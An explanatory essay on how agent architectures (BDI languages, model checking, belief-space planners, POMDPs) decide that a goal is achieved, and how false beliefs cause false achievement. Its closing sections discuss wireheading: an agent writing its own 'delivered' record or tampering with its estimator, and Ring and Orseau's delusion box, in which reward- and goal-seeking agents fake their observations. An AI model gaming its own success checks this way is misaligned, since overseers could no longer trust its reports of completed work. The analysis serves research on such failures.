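An agent that runs Winikoff and colleagues' instruction Goal(s, P, f) stops as soon as it believes the success condition s or the failure condition f, even in the middle of a plan. If a plan finishes and the agent believes neither, it tries again.

This helps their cat in several ways. If someone moves a chair it needs, its plan fails but its goal remains, so it finds another route along a shelf. If it finds food on the shelf, it eats there and abandons the rest of the route. If it reaches the table and finds no food, it keeps the goal even though every jump succeeded.

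The cat can notice that the table is empty because its belief about the food comes from looking, and jumping does not add "I am at the food" to its memory. A separate success condition would not help the delivery robot listed in the table above, because its carrying action itself adds the belief that the parcel has arrived. The goal test therefore succeeds whenever the plan does.

Adding a look at the end of the robot's plan is not always enough, and *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) gives a framework that shows why. It describes a goal by the conditions under which an agent activates, suspends or drops it, and the agent tests all these conditions against its beliefs. The programmer chooses whether the agent tests them while a plan is running, after the plan has finished, or both. The table applies three of the paper's goal types to the plan "carry, then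 look", assuming that carry still adds p4 to the beliefs and that the parcel has fallen.

| Type of goal | When the robot drops it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Perform goal | when a plan has run to its end | The robot sees that the parcel is missing and drops the goal anyway |
| Achievement goal, tested throughout | as soon as it believes p4 | The robot drops the goal after carrying and never looks |
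| Achievement goal, tested after each plan | when a plan has ended and it believes p4 | The robot looks, corrects its belief and makes a new plan |

In the second row, the robot cancels its check because it already believes it has succeeded. Testing throughout also lets the cat stop for food on the shelf, so a programmer who removes it prevents the agent from benefiting from luck partway through a plan. A better remedy is to change what the carrying action records. If it records only "tray lowered in room 4", and only the look can add "parcel in room 4", the robot can test its goal throughout and still make the check.

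The framework also includes *query goals*, which are goals to find something out. An agent achieves a query goal about φ when it believes φ or believes ¬φ. Suppose the recipient asks the robot from the failed delivery to find out whether the parcel is in room 4. The robot already believes that it is, so it drops the query goal without looking.

### Goals achieved by luck in CANPLAN2

Winikoff and colleagues set out their instruction in a language called CAN. Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, observed that agents in CAN and its successor CANPLAN could sometimes go on pursuing a goal that had already been achieved. Their own language, CANPLAN2, prevents this by making the agent go through a fixed cycle:

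1. It carries out one step of one of its plans.
2. It takes in all waiting events, including reports from its sensors.
3. It drops every goal whose success or failure condition now follows from its beliefs.

Suppose a colleague carries the parcel to room 4 while the robot is elsewhere. If a sensor reports the parcel's arrival, the robot drops the delivery in the same cycle, whatever it is doing. Sardina and Padgham prove that if an agent starts with no active goals that it believes achieved or failed, it will have none after every cycle. They explain this as the agent never desiring goals that are "currently true", which is stronger than what they prove. If no sensor reports the parcel, the robot continues with a delivery that someone else has completed, and the theorem still holds.

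The same cycle offers some protection against a failed action. Like STRIPS, CANPLAN2 adds an action's listed effects to the agent's beliefs when the agent performs it, so a failed attempt to carry the parcel still adds p4. But the robot reads its sensors before it reviews its goals. If a sensor reports in the same cycle that the parcel is not in room 4, the robot deletes p4 in step 2 and keeps the goal in step 3. If the report comes only after the robot's next action, the robot has already dropped the goal.

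A programmer can handle late reports with a *motivation rule*, which makes the agent consider a new goal when it forms a certain belief. In Sardina and Padgham's example, a cleaning robot may adopt the goal of cleaning a room when it believes that the room is dirty and that the robot itself isn't busy. A similar rule could make the delivery robot start again when it sees the parcel in the corridor.

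CANPLAN2 also arranges goals in a hierarchy. If an agent wants to quench its thirst and the shop has no soda, it can drop the subgoal of buying soda and buy water instead. When the agent believes a higher goal has been achieved, it drops all the subgoals that served it. A robot that falsely believes it has delivered a parcel can therefore also drop the goals of fetching the parcel and finding a free route, even though it has made no mistake about either.

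### When a message removes a goal

*Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes performing an action from achieving its effects. A KGP (Knowledge, Goals and Plan) agent records which actions its body managed to perform, but even these may not have had their intended effects. For example, an agent may email a hotel to book a room after another agent has taken the last one, or may forget to include a credit card number. The agent can therefore sense an action's effects afterwards, and the programmer can mark the actions that need this check.

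In one of their examples, a businessman's digital assistant has to get a plane ticket from Madrid to Denver and a US visa. The assistant checks that it has an internet connection and can buy a ticket to Denver online, and then buys one. The visa application requires a US address, so the assistant books a hotel in Denver. A step called State Revision removes goals that the assistant believes have been achieved.

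The example contains no check that the hotel accepted the booking. One of the assistant's rules is that booking a hotel in the United States provides an address, so even if the last room had gone, it could infer that it had an address and remove that goal. Because having an address is a precondition for applying for a visa, the assistant would then apply without the address it needed. Another rule is that applying for a visa provides a visa, so it could remove the visa goal as well.

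Messages can mislead an agent in the same way. In another of Kakas and colleagues' examples, a railway station's agent does not know when a train from Rome will arrive until a central office sends it the time. The station agent records that it received the message, and this record is true even if the time is wrong. But it also has a rule that it possesses any information that any agent has told it. If its goal were to find out the arrival time, a message with the wrong time would satisfy that goal. The agent would then stop asking and pass the wrong time on to passengers.

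The consequences could be worse in an example from *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, by Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, in which three robots search for survivors of an air crash. Bravo finds a survivor and calls for help, and Alpha adopts the goal of getting the survivor to base. Before Alpha arrives, Bravo sends a message that the survivor is already there, so Alpha returns to its search. Thangarajah and colleagues assume the message is true. If Bravo were mistaken, perhaps because the survivor had fallen off on the way, both robots would drop the goal and the survivor would be left without help.

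Alpha could go to the base and look, but its battery lasts only four hours and other survivors may be waiting. If Bravo's messages are nearly always right, accepting them probably saves more people than checking each one. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues' framework allows a precaution that takes less time. A programmer could have a message suspend a goal and let only an observation remove it. Alpha would return to its search but keep its goal for that survivor in memory, and could resume it if nobody at the base reported the survivor's arrival.

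### Treating whatever is not believed as false

Many belief bases are lists of positive facts, such as "there is food on the table". In classical logic, such a list never entails that something is *not* the case. A language can get negative conclusions from it by making the *closed-world assumption*, which treats anything the agent does not believe as false. Travellers make the same assumption about a railway timetable when they conclude that there is no train at noon because none is listed.

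The assumption is safe if the list is complete. If facts are missing, the kind of error depends on which condition the agent tests.

| Condition the agent tests | Example | Likely error when a fact is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Success, stated positively | The parcel is in room 4 | Missed achievement: the robot believes the parcel is elsewhere |
| Success, stated negatively | No parcels are left in the mailroom | False achievement: the robot stops with a parcel still there |
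| Failure, stated negatively | There is no food anywhere | The cat gives up although there is food |
| Something to maintain, stated positively | The parcel stays in room 4 | False alarm: the robot sets out to recover a parcel that has not moved |

The closed-world assumption is not a valid inference, so it can lead an agent to conclude falsely that it has achieved its goal, even when every recorded belief is true. Suppose the mailroom holds four parcels and the robot's list correctly records three of them. The robot delivers those three, crosses them off and concludes that no parcels are left.

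In CANPLAN2, a sensor report that some fact b is false deletes b from the beliefs. If the belief base holds only positive facts, as Sardina and Padgham note it does in practice, the agent is left as if it had never known anything about b. Their cleaning robot has the goal that the room not be dirty. With such a belief base, the robot can believe it has achieved this goal only by treating a missing record of dirt as proof that the room is clean. If it loses the record, it will count the room as clean. The motivation rule that would make it start cleaning also requires the lost record, so it may never clean the room.

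The closed-world assumption can also make an agent give up too soon. Winikoff and colleagues let the cat's goal fail if there is no food anywhere, and they give the cat plans for finding food. Under the assumption, a cat that does not yet know where any food is would immediately conclude that there is none and give up before trying those plans. Without the assumption, a cat whose beliefs are all positive facts could never conclude that there is no food, and it might search forever in a house that has none. A failure condition such as "I have searched every room and found nothing" would avoid both problems, because the cat can keep a complete record of its own searches.

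The assumption has an advantage for maintenance goals. A robot that has discarded its last sighting of the parcel now believes the parcel is gone, so it sets out to recover it instead of waiting. Whether this is better than waiting depends on how bad an unnecessary trip would be.

Languages can also distinguish "not believed" from "believed false". KGP sensing can return true, false or no answer, and the agent records a negative observation as a separate fact. In GOAL, a rule can test for the absence of a belief without concluding anything about the world. De Boer and colleagues' example agent, which buys books online, searches for a book if it does not believe the book is already in its shopping cart. If the record is missing, it may search for a book that is already there. But a programmer can write a separate rule that makes the agent check the world before acting when it believes neither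 φ nor ¬φ.

### What model checking proves about an agent

*Model checking* is a way of proving that a system has a property by examining all its possible executions. Program model checking examines the executions of the actual code. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes how Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) does this for agents with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. Similar tools exist for other languages, and *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) mentions one for GOAL.

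AJPF checks formulas of temporal logic extended with operators for what the agent believes or intends. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example that an agent will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location". This property has the same form as Rao and Georgeff's first theorem, in which a committed agent inevitably comes to believe φ, but AJPF establishes it for a particular program instead of for every agent that obeys certain axioms. The property still concerns only the belief, so the robot whose carrying action always adds p4 would pass a check that it eventually believes the parcel is in room 4, even if the parcel falls off on some runs.

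A proof can be more useful if it concerns what the agent does once it has a belief, such as "whenever the robot believes there is dangerous radiation, it will come to intend to leave". If the checker allows the sensors to give any reading at any time, a property that holds on every execution holds whether the readings are true or false. The proof then shows that the program responds properly to its beliefs, but engineers need separate evidence, such as tests of the radiation sensor, that the beliefs will be accurate. Allowing any reading also makes "eventually believes" properties hard to prove, because on some executions the sensors never report the goal as achieved.

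*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) applies AJPF to a robot in a nuclear waste store. AJPF checks whether the software component that makes high-level decisions meets its contract, which states what the component must guarantee. Two of the agent's plans start when it acquires a belief that there is danger from radiation at its current location. Another plan has a guard that requires the agent to have no such belief. If the radiation sensor failed and sent nothing, the agent would not acquire the belief, so the first two plans would not start and the guard would not block the other. The program would be running exactly as written, but the robot would be treating the lack of a reading as if it meant safety, as with the closed-world assumption.

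A checker can compare an agent's beliefs with facts if it also has a model of the environment. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* notes that if the environment is a Java program, AJPF can check the agent and the environment together. The property language in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) has an operator for percepts, which it defines as properties that are true in the environment. With operators for belief and percepts, an engineer can write □(Bφ → Pφ), meaning that whenever the agent believes φ, φ is true in the modelled environment. This is the true-belief axiom for a single goal, and the engineer can check it instead of assuming it.

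The result of verification depends on which failures the engineer included in the model. If carrying always works in the modelled building, the delivery robot passes. If the parcel can slide off the tray, the checker will find a run in which the robot believes p4 while the parcel is in the corridor. The engineer can then make the robot look before it records p4, and run the check again. But if the model leaves out people who move parcels in the real building, the revised robot may pass the check and still stop with a stale belief.

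Some models also include the probability of each failure. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes a system that translates an agent program and a model of its environment into the input language of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. While running, the agent can also query the model to compare the consequences of its choices. Suppose the engineer estimates that the tray loses one parcel in a hundred, and the robot never checks the tray. The checker would then calculate a 1% probability that a single delivery ends in false achievement. If the tray actually loses one in ten, the calculation is still correct for the model, but the real probability is 10%.

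## Planning when the agent is unsure whether the goal holds

An engineer can use PRISM to estimate how often a delivery robot's tray will lose a parcel, but the robot still either believes the parcel is in room 4 or does not. Other planning methods let the agent represent its own uncertainty as a set of states it considers possible or as a probability for each state.

### Testing the goal in every possible state

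Suppose the robot has lost its log and considers two states possible, one with the parcel in room 1 and one with the parcel in room 4. Its goal test succeeds only if φ is true in every state it considers possible, so the test fails. The robot then looks into room 1, finds it empty and rules out that state. φ is true in the remaining state, so the test succeeds and the robot can stop without having carried anything.

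This goal test uses Rao and Georgeff's definition of belief. It is guaranteed to be right only if the true state is in the set, as the true-belief axiom requires. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) defines knowledge (Kφ) similarly, but counts only the possible worlds that agree with what the agent has sensed. This "knowledge" can also be false, because the real world may not be among those worlds.

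The true state stays in the set if it starts there, if the robot allows for every possible outcome of its actions and every change other people can make, and if each observation removes only states in which that observation could not have occurred. But Roos points out in *The semantics of behavior* that an agent may incorrectly believe that an action always has a certain effect. A robot that thinks carrying always works will change its belief from "the parcel is in room 1" to "the parcel is in room 4" while the parcel lies in the corridor.

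Looking afterwards may not correct this robot's false belief. Its only possible state has the parcel in room 4, so if it sees an empty room, it removes that state and has none left. "φ is true in every state in the set" is now trivially true, because the set is empty. A program that applied the test literally would therefore count the goal as achieved just after seeing that it was not. This follows from the definition of Kφ, and Belle sets aside the general problem of revising beliefs that an observation contradicts. A programmer should treat an empty set as a sign that the model is wrong.

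Larger sets of possible states are safer but make the test harder to pass. If the robot allows for falls, thefts and camera errors, the parcel will always be missing in some possible state, so the robot will never stop.

### Success that the agent does not know about

A plan can also make φ true without the agent knowing it. In one of Belle's examples, a robot's goal is for an object, d, to be broken, and its plan is to pick d up and drop it. The robot knows that glass is fragile, but it doesn't know that d is glass. When d breaks, the robot doesn't know it, which is a missed achievement.

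One remedy is to add a sensing action, so that the robot tests whether d is glass before dropping it. The test doesn't change what happens to d, but it lets the robot know the result. The other remedy is to give the robot a fact it lacks. Let Σ₀ be the facts that are true at the start and Σ₀′ the facts the robot believes. If the plan makes φ true but the robot doesn't know it, the remedy is to find a fact α in Σ₀ but not in Σ₀′ such that a robot that also believed α would know φ after the plan, and would know that it could carry the plan out. The smallest such α, here "d is glass", explains the failure. Belle suggests adding facts only when extra sensing would not be enough.

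If the robot has a false belief, the correction replaces it with the true one. Suppose the delivery robot puts the parcel down in room 4 but has misread the sign and thinks it is in room 3. The smallest correction replaces "this is room 3" with "this is room 4" and leaves the robot's other beliefs unchanged.

Someone other than the robot has to supply the correction, and Belle treats a user's knowledge as the truth. The definition for false beliefs requires that the plan actually achieves φ, so it covers missed achievement. It could be adapted to false achievement to look for the smallest false belief whose removal would stop the robot from concluding φ. That would still not help the robot that thinks carrying always works, because Belle assumes agents are right about what their actions do.

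### Stopping at a probability

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2013), in *Integrated task and motion planning in belief space*, argue that a household robot can't sense enough to remove all its important uncertainty. They therefore have it track the probability b that φ is true, given everything it has done and observed, and stop only when b is at least some threshold θ, such as 0.95.

If the robot's model is correct, at most a fraction 1 − θ of its stops are false achievements. The model is correct if its probabilities for starting situations, action outcomes and sensor readings match the real frequencies, and the robot updates b by the rules of probability.

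1. Take a history *h* of actions and readings after which the robot stops. Among all runs with this history, φ is true in a share b(*h*).
2. The robot stops only if b(*h*) ≥ θ, so φ is false in at most 1 − θ of these runs.
3. This holds for every history at which the robot stops. Its stops as a whole are a mixture of these groups, so φ is false in at most 1 − θ of them too.

In symbols, P(¬φ | stop) = Σ P(*h* | stop)(1 − b(*h*)) ≤ 1 − θ, where the sum runs over the histories at which the robot stops.

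The stopping rule can otherwise be anything that uses only the history. For example, the robot may look up to ten times and stop the first time b reaches θ. This avoids the problem with repeating a statistical test until it gives the desired result, because b accounts for every reading, including the negative ones. The guarantee would no longer hold if the robot kept only its positive readings.

The bound applies to the long-run average over all the robot's stops. If heavy parcels fall more often and the robot does not record weight, more than 5% of its stops with heavy parcels may be wrong even though the overall share is within the limit. The bound also does not limit missed achievement, since a robot that never stops satisfies it.

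Probability thresholds also behave differently from sets of possible states when a robot has several goals. If φ and ψ are each true in every possible state, so is their conjunction. But if a robot assigns a probability of 0.95 to each of twenty parcels having arrived, and the errors are independent, the probability that all twenty have arrived is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A designer who cares whether every parcel arrives should have the robot test the combined goal.

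### What the robot can expect from a look

Suppose the robot has carried the parcel and now believes with probability 0.90 that it is in room 4. It has a sensor that reads positive in 95% of cases where the parcel is there and in 10% of cases where it is not. In 1,000 such deliveries, the average results would be:

| | Parcel in room 4 | Parcel elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive reading** | 855 | 10 | 865 |
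| **Negative reading** | 45 | 90 | 135 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

After a positive reading, the robot's belief rises to 855/865, or 0.988, so the robot can stop. After a negative reading, its belief falls to 45/135, or 0.333. If the robot stops only after positive readings, about 12 in every 1,000 stops will be false achievements, well below the 50 that a threshold of 0.95 allows.

Before it looks, the robot has an 86.5% chance of ending up at 0.988 and a 13.5% chance of ending up at 0.333. The average of these, weighted by their chances, is 0.90, exactly what it believes already. This is true for any sensor that the robot models correctly. If b₊ and b₋ are its beliefs after each reading, then:

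P(+)·b₊ + P(−)·b₋ = P(φ and +) + P(φ and −) = P(φ) = b

So the robot cannot expect to raise its confidence merely by looking. If it could, it should already be more confident.

The same equation limits the agent's chance of reaching the threshold by looking alone. Suppose it reaches θ with probability *q* and then stops looking. Its average final belief is at least *q*θ, and this average must equal b, so *q* is at most b/θ. A robot that starts at 0.30 has at most a 32% chance of reaching 0.95 however many times it looks, so it has to carry the parcel to do better.

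### A sensor that repeats a cached record

Now suppose the "sensor" is a status page that only repeats the word "delivered", which the robot's own software stored after carrying the parcel. The page reads positive every time, but the robot still uses the figures of 95% and 10%, so it raises its belief from 0.90 to 0.988. The true probability stays at 0.90, because the page would have shown the same word if the parcel had fallen. In 1,000 stops, the robot wrongly judges the goal achieved about 100 times, while its belief implies about 12.

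Raising the threshold does not reduce the number of false achievements. If the robot treats a second reading of the page as independent evidence, its belief rises to 0.999 and it expects about one false achievement in 1,000, but there are still about 100. The proof of the error bound fails because its first step requires φ to be true in a share b(*h*) of the runs, which is not the case here.

A sensor that is only sometimes stale causes fewer false achievements. If the page returns the cached word in one check out of ten and works properly otherwise, about 22 in every 1,000 stops after a positive reading are false achievements, nearly twice as many as the robot expects.

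An engineer may be able to detect the fully cached page without going to room 4. According to the robot's model, 13.5% of readings should be negative, so the chance of thirty deliveries in a row without a negative reading would be about 1.3%. A long run of positive readings is therefore evidence against the model. The engineer can correct the model by setting the probability of a positive reading to 100% in both true and false cases. Reading the page then doesn't change the robot's belief.

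### A belief that loses value with time

Even a good reading goes out of date. Suppose people remove parcels from room 4 at a rate of 0.05 an hour and never bring them back. If the robot's belief was 0.988 when it looked, then *t* hours later it should be:

b(*t*) = 0.988 × e^(−0.05*t*)

After 10 unobserved hours, a parcel that the robot recorded as delivered has about a 0.60 probability of being there, so about 400 of every 1,000 such parcels are missing. A robot whose model doesn't include a rate of removal still believes each parcel is there with probability 0.988.

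The robot's belief that the parcel is still in place falls below the 0.95 threshold after about 48 minutes. Whether this matters depends on the kind of goal. A robot with an achievement goal stopped when its belief met the threshold, and the error bound covers only that moment. A robot with a maintenance goal should go back and check. A robot that must also deliver a letter should check too if the delivery takes an hour, because by then its belief about the parcel is only 0.94, and its belief that the combined goal holds can't be higher.

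The longer the robot waits, the more evidence it needs. After ten hours, one positive reading raises its belief that the goal holds from 0.60 to only 0.93, so it has to look twice to get past 0.95.

### A planner that aims at a belief

In Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's system, the goal is a set of belief states, such as all those in which "the cup is in the cupboard" has a probability above 0.95. The top-level program keeps planning and acting until the current belief state is in that set. After every action, a *state estimator* updates the belief state from the action and the resulting observation.

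Their simplest example has one object and three locations, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The robot must become at least 95% sure that the object is in location 0. Moving the object fails 20% of the time. Even if the robot were certain where the object started, a move would leave it only 80% sure, so no move can meet the goal by itself. Working backwards from the goal, the planner finds that the last step has to be a look. For that look to be enough, the robot must already be about 67% sure that the object is in location 0. A move can achieve this if the robot is at least 83% sure where the object started.

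At the start, the robot assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to the object being in locations 0, 1 and 2. It first plans to look in location 0 twice, because the object may already be there and looking takes less effort than finding and moving it. It doesn't see the object, so it makes a new plan and looks in location 2, then in location 0 again, but still doesn't see it. It then finds the object in location 1, moves it to location 0 and looks there before stopping. The GOAL robot would have skipped that last look because it added "parcel in room 4" to its beliefs after every carry.

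Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez found that the state estimator had to be as accurate as possible, while the planner could use a much rougher model. If a plan goes wrong, the robot can see that its belief state is not what it predicted and plan again. But the goal test relies on the estimator's output, so an error there carries over into the test. Their system assumes that the robot never mistakes one object for another and that objects stay still unless the robot is holding them. If the robot mistook the wrong cup for the right one, or someone moved the cup after the robot last looked, its belief state could still be in the goal set. And since the goal is a set of beliefs, an agent that could tamper with its own estimator could pass the test without touching the cup.

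Planners of this kind have to approximate. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* shows that no algorithm can determine, for every probabilistic planning problem, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold.

### Charging the agent by the true state

The designer has to justify a threshold of 0.95. The designer can instead set a penalty for stopping when the goal doesn't hold, and let the planner work out how sure the agent should be before it stops. The usual framework is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, in which an agent chooses actions for their rewards or penalties without seeing the state directly.

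Hansen (2007), in *Indefinite-Horizon POMDPs with Action-Based Termination*, added an explicit action for stopping. *Achieving Goals in Decentralized POMDPs* (Amato and Zilberstein, 2009) describes a model in which the agent can take this terminal action at any step and receives a reward that depends on the true state. Every other action has a negative reward, so the agent is penalized for each step it continues.

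In *HTN-Style Planning in Relational POMDPs Using First-Order FSCs*, Müller and Biundo describe a system that helps someone redecorate an apartment. Its "finish" action incurs a large penalty if any room's colour differs from the one the user wants. The system can't observe the user's wishes directly, but it can ask about each room for a small penalty and get a reliable answer. A plan that paints every room white and finishes without asking risks the large penalty.

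In some models, the agent does not have to decide when to stop. Horák, Bošanský and Chatterjee study one such model in *Goal-HSVI*, the Goal-POMDP, in which the agent minimizes its expected total cost until it reaches a target state.

| Model | What ends the run | False achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-POMDP | The true state becomes a target state | Cannot occur |
| Belief threshold | The agent's belief in φ reaches θ | At most 1 − θ of stops, if the model is correct |
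| Terminal action | The agent decides to stop, and pays according to the true state | As often as the costs make it worth risking |

A Goal-POMDP suits a chase that ends when the robot catches its target, but not a delivery, where nothing stops the robot when the parcel arrives.

The charge depends on the true state, which the robot can't read when it decides whether to stop. If the charge for leaving without having delivered the parcel is L, the robot calculates an expected charge of (1 − b)L from its own belief. A false belief therefore misleads it just as it would a robot with a threshold. With L = 100 and the cached status page, the robot expects a charge of about 1.2 per stop but actually incurs an average of 10. If someone records the charges, perhaps by counting complaints from recipients, the total will reveal the mistake, whereas a threshold test has no such record built in.

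The charge also limits how long it makes sense to continue. At a belief of 0.90, stopping at once has an expected cost of 10, so if every further step costs at least 1, a plan that takes more than ten further steps on average is worse than stopping now. Amato and Zilberstein use similar reasoning to limit the length of the plans their algorithm examines for teams. In their model, the run ends only when all the agents take a terminal action at the same step. For example, two agents trying to meet must both decide to stay put, each judging from its own observations whether they are in the same place.

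### When one more check is worth its cost

The POMDP framework treats acting to change the world and acting to gain information the same way. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) note that every action generally does both. Stopping to ask a question delays a robot, and a robot that drives forward may crash and learn that it is in a dead end. The best plan therefore accounts for the value of the information each action provides.

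For a single look, the calculation is short. Suppose that leaving without having delivered the parcel costs L = 100, and that the robot can instead search for the parcel and deliver it for certain at a cost of R = 20. Without another look, the lowest expected cost is the smaller of (1 − b)L and R, which can be written V(b). A look that costs *c* is worth taking if:

*c* < V(b) − [P(+)·V(b₊) + P(−)·V(b₋)]

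At b = 0.90, stopping costs 10 on average and searching costs 20, so V(b) is 10. After a positive reading, the robot stops at an expected cost of 1.2. After a negative reading, stopping would cost 67 on average, so the robot searches at a cost of 20. Weighted by the probability of each reading, the costs of 1.2 and 20 average 3.7. The look is therefore worth taking if it costs less than 6.3, the difference between 10 and 3.7.

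All of this gain comes from the negative readings, because a look helps only if some reading would change what the robot does next. If the robot were going to stop whatever the sensor showed, its average belief after the look would be the same as before, and so would its average expected charge.

A second look can be worthless because the robot would stop whatever the result. After one positive reading, its belief is 0.988. A negative reading would lower that to 0.83, but stopping would still have a lower expected loss (17) than searching (20). If the parcel contained urgent medicine and L were 1,000, a negative reading would make the robot search, and the second look would be worth about 9. A robot with a fixed threshold of 0.95 would stop after the first positive reading in both cases.

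A robot that considers only one look at a time can undervalue checking. With L = 100, two negative readings after the first positive one would lower its belief to 0.21 and make a search worthwhile. A plan to look again, and to look once more if that reading is negative, is therefore worthwhile if the penalty for each look is less than about 0.66. Solving a POMDP fully requires comparing whole plans like this one, which is part of why POMDPs are hard to solve.

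The calculation uses the same sensor model as the robot's belief. A robot that trusts the cached status page will calculate that checking it is worth 6.3. The real value is zero, because the page never gives the negative reading that would send the robot back to look for the parcel.

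## Arguments about whether a goal concerns the world or the agent's own belief

The robot that trusts a cached status page is mistaken about a sensor, but suppose it could also write to the page. It could then store "delivered" and pass its own goal test without going to room 4. Whether it has any reason to do this depends on whether its goal is about the delivery or about its own belief. Most of the agents described so far stop when they believe φ, which might suggest that the belief is their real goal. Philosophers disputed the same inference about human desire decades before anyone built such a robot.

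### Desire as a discomfort that ends

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell tried to explain desire through behaviour. A hungry animal moves about and sniffs for food until it has eaten, and then it may lie down and sleep. Russell called this series of movements a *behaviour-cycle*. A cycle tends to cause a certain result and continues until it does, unless death, an accident or a new cycle interrupts it. The *purpose* of the cycle is the result that ends it, and the animal desires that result while the cycle lasts. The animal need not have food in mind. It is moved by *discomfort*, the property a sensation has when it causes movements that tend to stop the sensation.

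People also have beliefs about what they want. Russell thought these beliefs could easily be wrong, because only experience shows what will end a discomfort. In his example, a jilted lover wants revenge but is too vain and civilized to admit it. He feels restless and decides he wants to travel round the world, but finds the East disappointing.

The robot that misreads a door sign leaves the parcel in room 3, records "parcel in room 4" and stops. The parcel's arrival in room 4 can't have ended the robot's activity, because the parcel never got there. The record ended it, as it does when a delivery succeeds. If Russell's definition applied to robots, this robot's purpose would be to have that record.

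### Wittgenstein's punch

Ludwig Wittgenstein objected to views like Russell's, on which a desire is for whatever ends it. Suppose a man wants an apple but loses his appetite when someone punches him in the stomach. These views imply that he wanted the punch, because it ended his desire.

Peter Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, distinguishes fulfilling a desire from satisfying it. An event *fulfils* a desire if it makes the content of the desire true, and *satisfies* it if it ends the state that drove the behaviour. If Annie wants a ham sandwich, eating one fulfils her desire but may leave her hungry, while a cheese sandwich may satisfy the desire without fulfilling it. Wittgenstein held that the link between a wish and its content is logical, so what someone wishes for now does not depend on what happens later.

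In these terms, the robot's goal is fulfilled if φ is true and satisfied if the robot believes φ. A false achievement satisfies the goal without fulfilling it, and a missed achievement does the reverse. On Russell's theory, it is hard to see how the robot in room 3 has failed.

Those who think satisfaction is a state of mind can answer the punch example, because Russell's definition excludes interruptions and a painful blow presumably starts a new behaviour-cycle. A painless pill that removes the appetite is harder to exclude, but they can say that the man wanted his hunger to stop and wrongly believed that only an apple would stop it. That is plausible for hunger, and Russell expected people to make such mistakes. It is less plausible for a father who wants his children to be safe after his death. He will never experience their safety, and a comforting lie would end his worry as well as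 the truth would. If he would refuse the lie, his desire seems to be about the children.

Baumann sees much merit in Wittgenstein's criticism but argues that Russell noticed something important about how people know their own desires. For example, a woman who gets the job she thought she wanted and feels no satisfaction has some reason to doubt that it was what she wanted.

### The experience machine

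In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences they liked. Once inside, they would not know the experiences were unreal. Nozick thought we would have reason to refuse to enter, because we want to do certain things and not just feel as if we were doing them.

A defender of Russell can reply that the person deciding is still outside the machine and finds the thought of a deluded life unpleasant. Refusing ends that discomfort, so the refusal fits Russell's theory. But this doesn't explain why the thought should trouble someone who cares only about experiences and knows they would never notice the deception. The defender could instead give up the claim about desire and keep one about welfare. On this view, people want things outside their own minds, but only their experiences make their lives go better or worse.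 Nozick's example doesn't refute this, since people can want things that do them no good.

A person deciding whether to enter the machine judges the future by what they now believe will happen to them, while someone already inside would judge it by what the machine has led them to believe. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses the machine to contrast two designs for artificial agents. A *reinforcement-learning agent* would enter because it maximizes a numerical reward signal, but a *utility agent* would not, because it maximizes a function of the state of the environment.

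### Beliefs that make actions succeed

*Success semantics* explains what a belief is about through the actions it causes. In *Facts and Propositions* (1927), Frank Ramsey suggested that a chicken might count as believing a kind of caterpillar poisonous just because it avoids eating them after unpleasant experiences. The belief is true if the avoidance is useful. J. T. Whyte developed this idea in *Success Semantics* (1990), where a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it causes, together with a desire, will fulfil that desire. Suppose a robot delivering a parcel to room 4 believes "this is room 4" and puts the parcel down. The action fulfils the robot's goal only if the room is room 4, so that is the belief's truth condition.

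This explanation works only if success means that the goal is fulfilled. If success meant only that the robot stops and records a delivery, putting the parcel down in room 3 would also succeed, and "this is room 4" would count as true in any room. Someone who defines goals by what ends them therefore can't use success to explain how the robot's belief could be false. Success semantics is itself incomplete without a separate account of what makes the robot's goal a goal about the parcel.

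### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what very capable agents would do if they could rewrite their own observations. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment consistent with its history. A *delusion box* sits between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step, the agent sends an instruction to the environment and a program to the box. The environment produces an observation, the box applies the program to it, and the agent receives the result. At first the box passes observations on unchanged.

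Ring and Orseau consider four agents that differ in what they maximize.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in its observations | Sets the reward to its maximum of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Early success, as judged from its observations | Produces the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
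| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about the environment | Does not use the box consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be that confidence and r the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth more than P. Doing without it is worth less than P·r + (1 − P), because the reward can't exceed 1 even if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r), and may use it at a lower P. If r is 0.5, being about 67% sure is enough.

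The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence, because its utility for success halves with every step it takes. Suppose a single observation of the parcel in room 4 counts as success, and a real delivery takes six steps. Faking the observation is worth more than P/2, while delivering the parcel is worth 1/64. The agent therefore uses the box if P exceeds 1/32, or about 3%, and possibly at lower values.

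The knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly because it learns nothing from reading text it wrote itself. That doesn't make it a good delivery robot, since it values parcels only for the information it can get from them.

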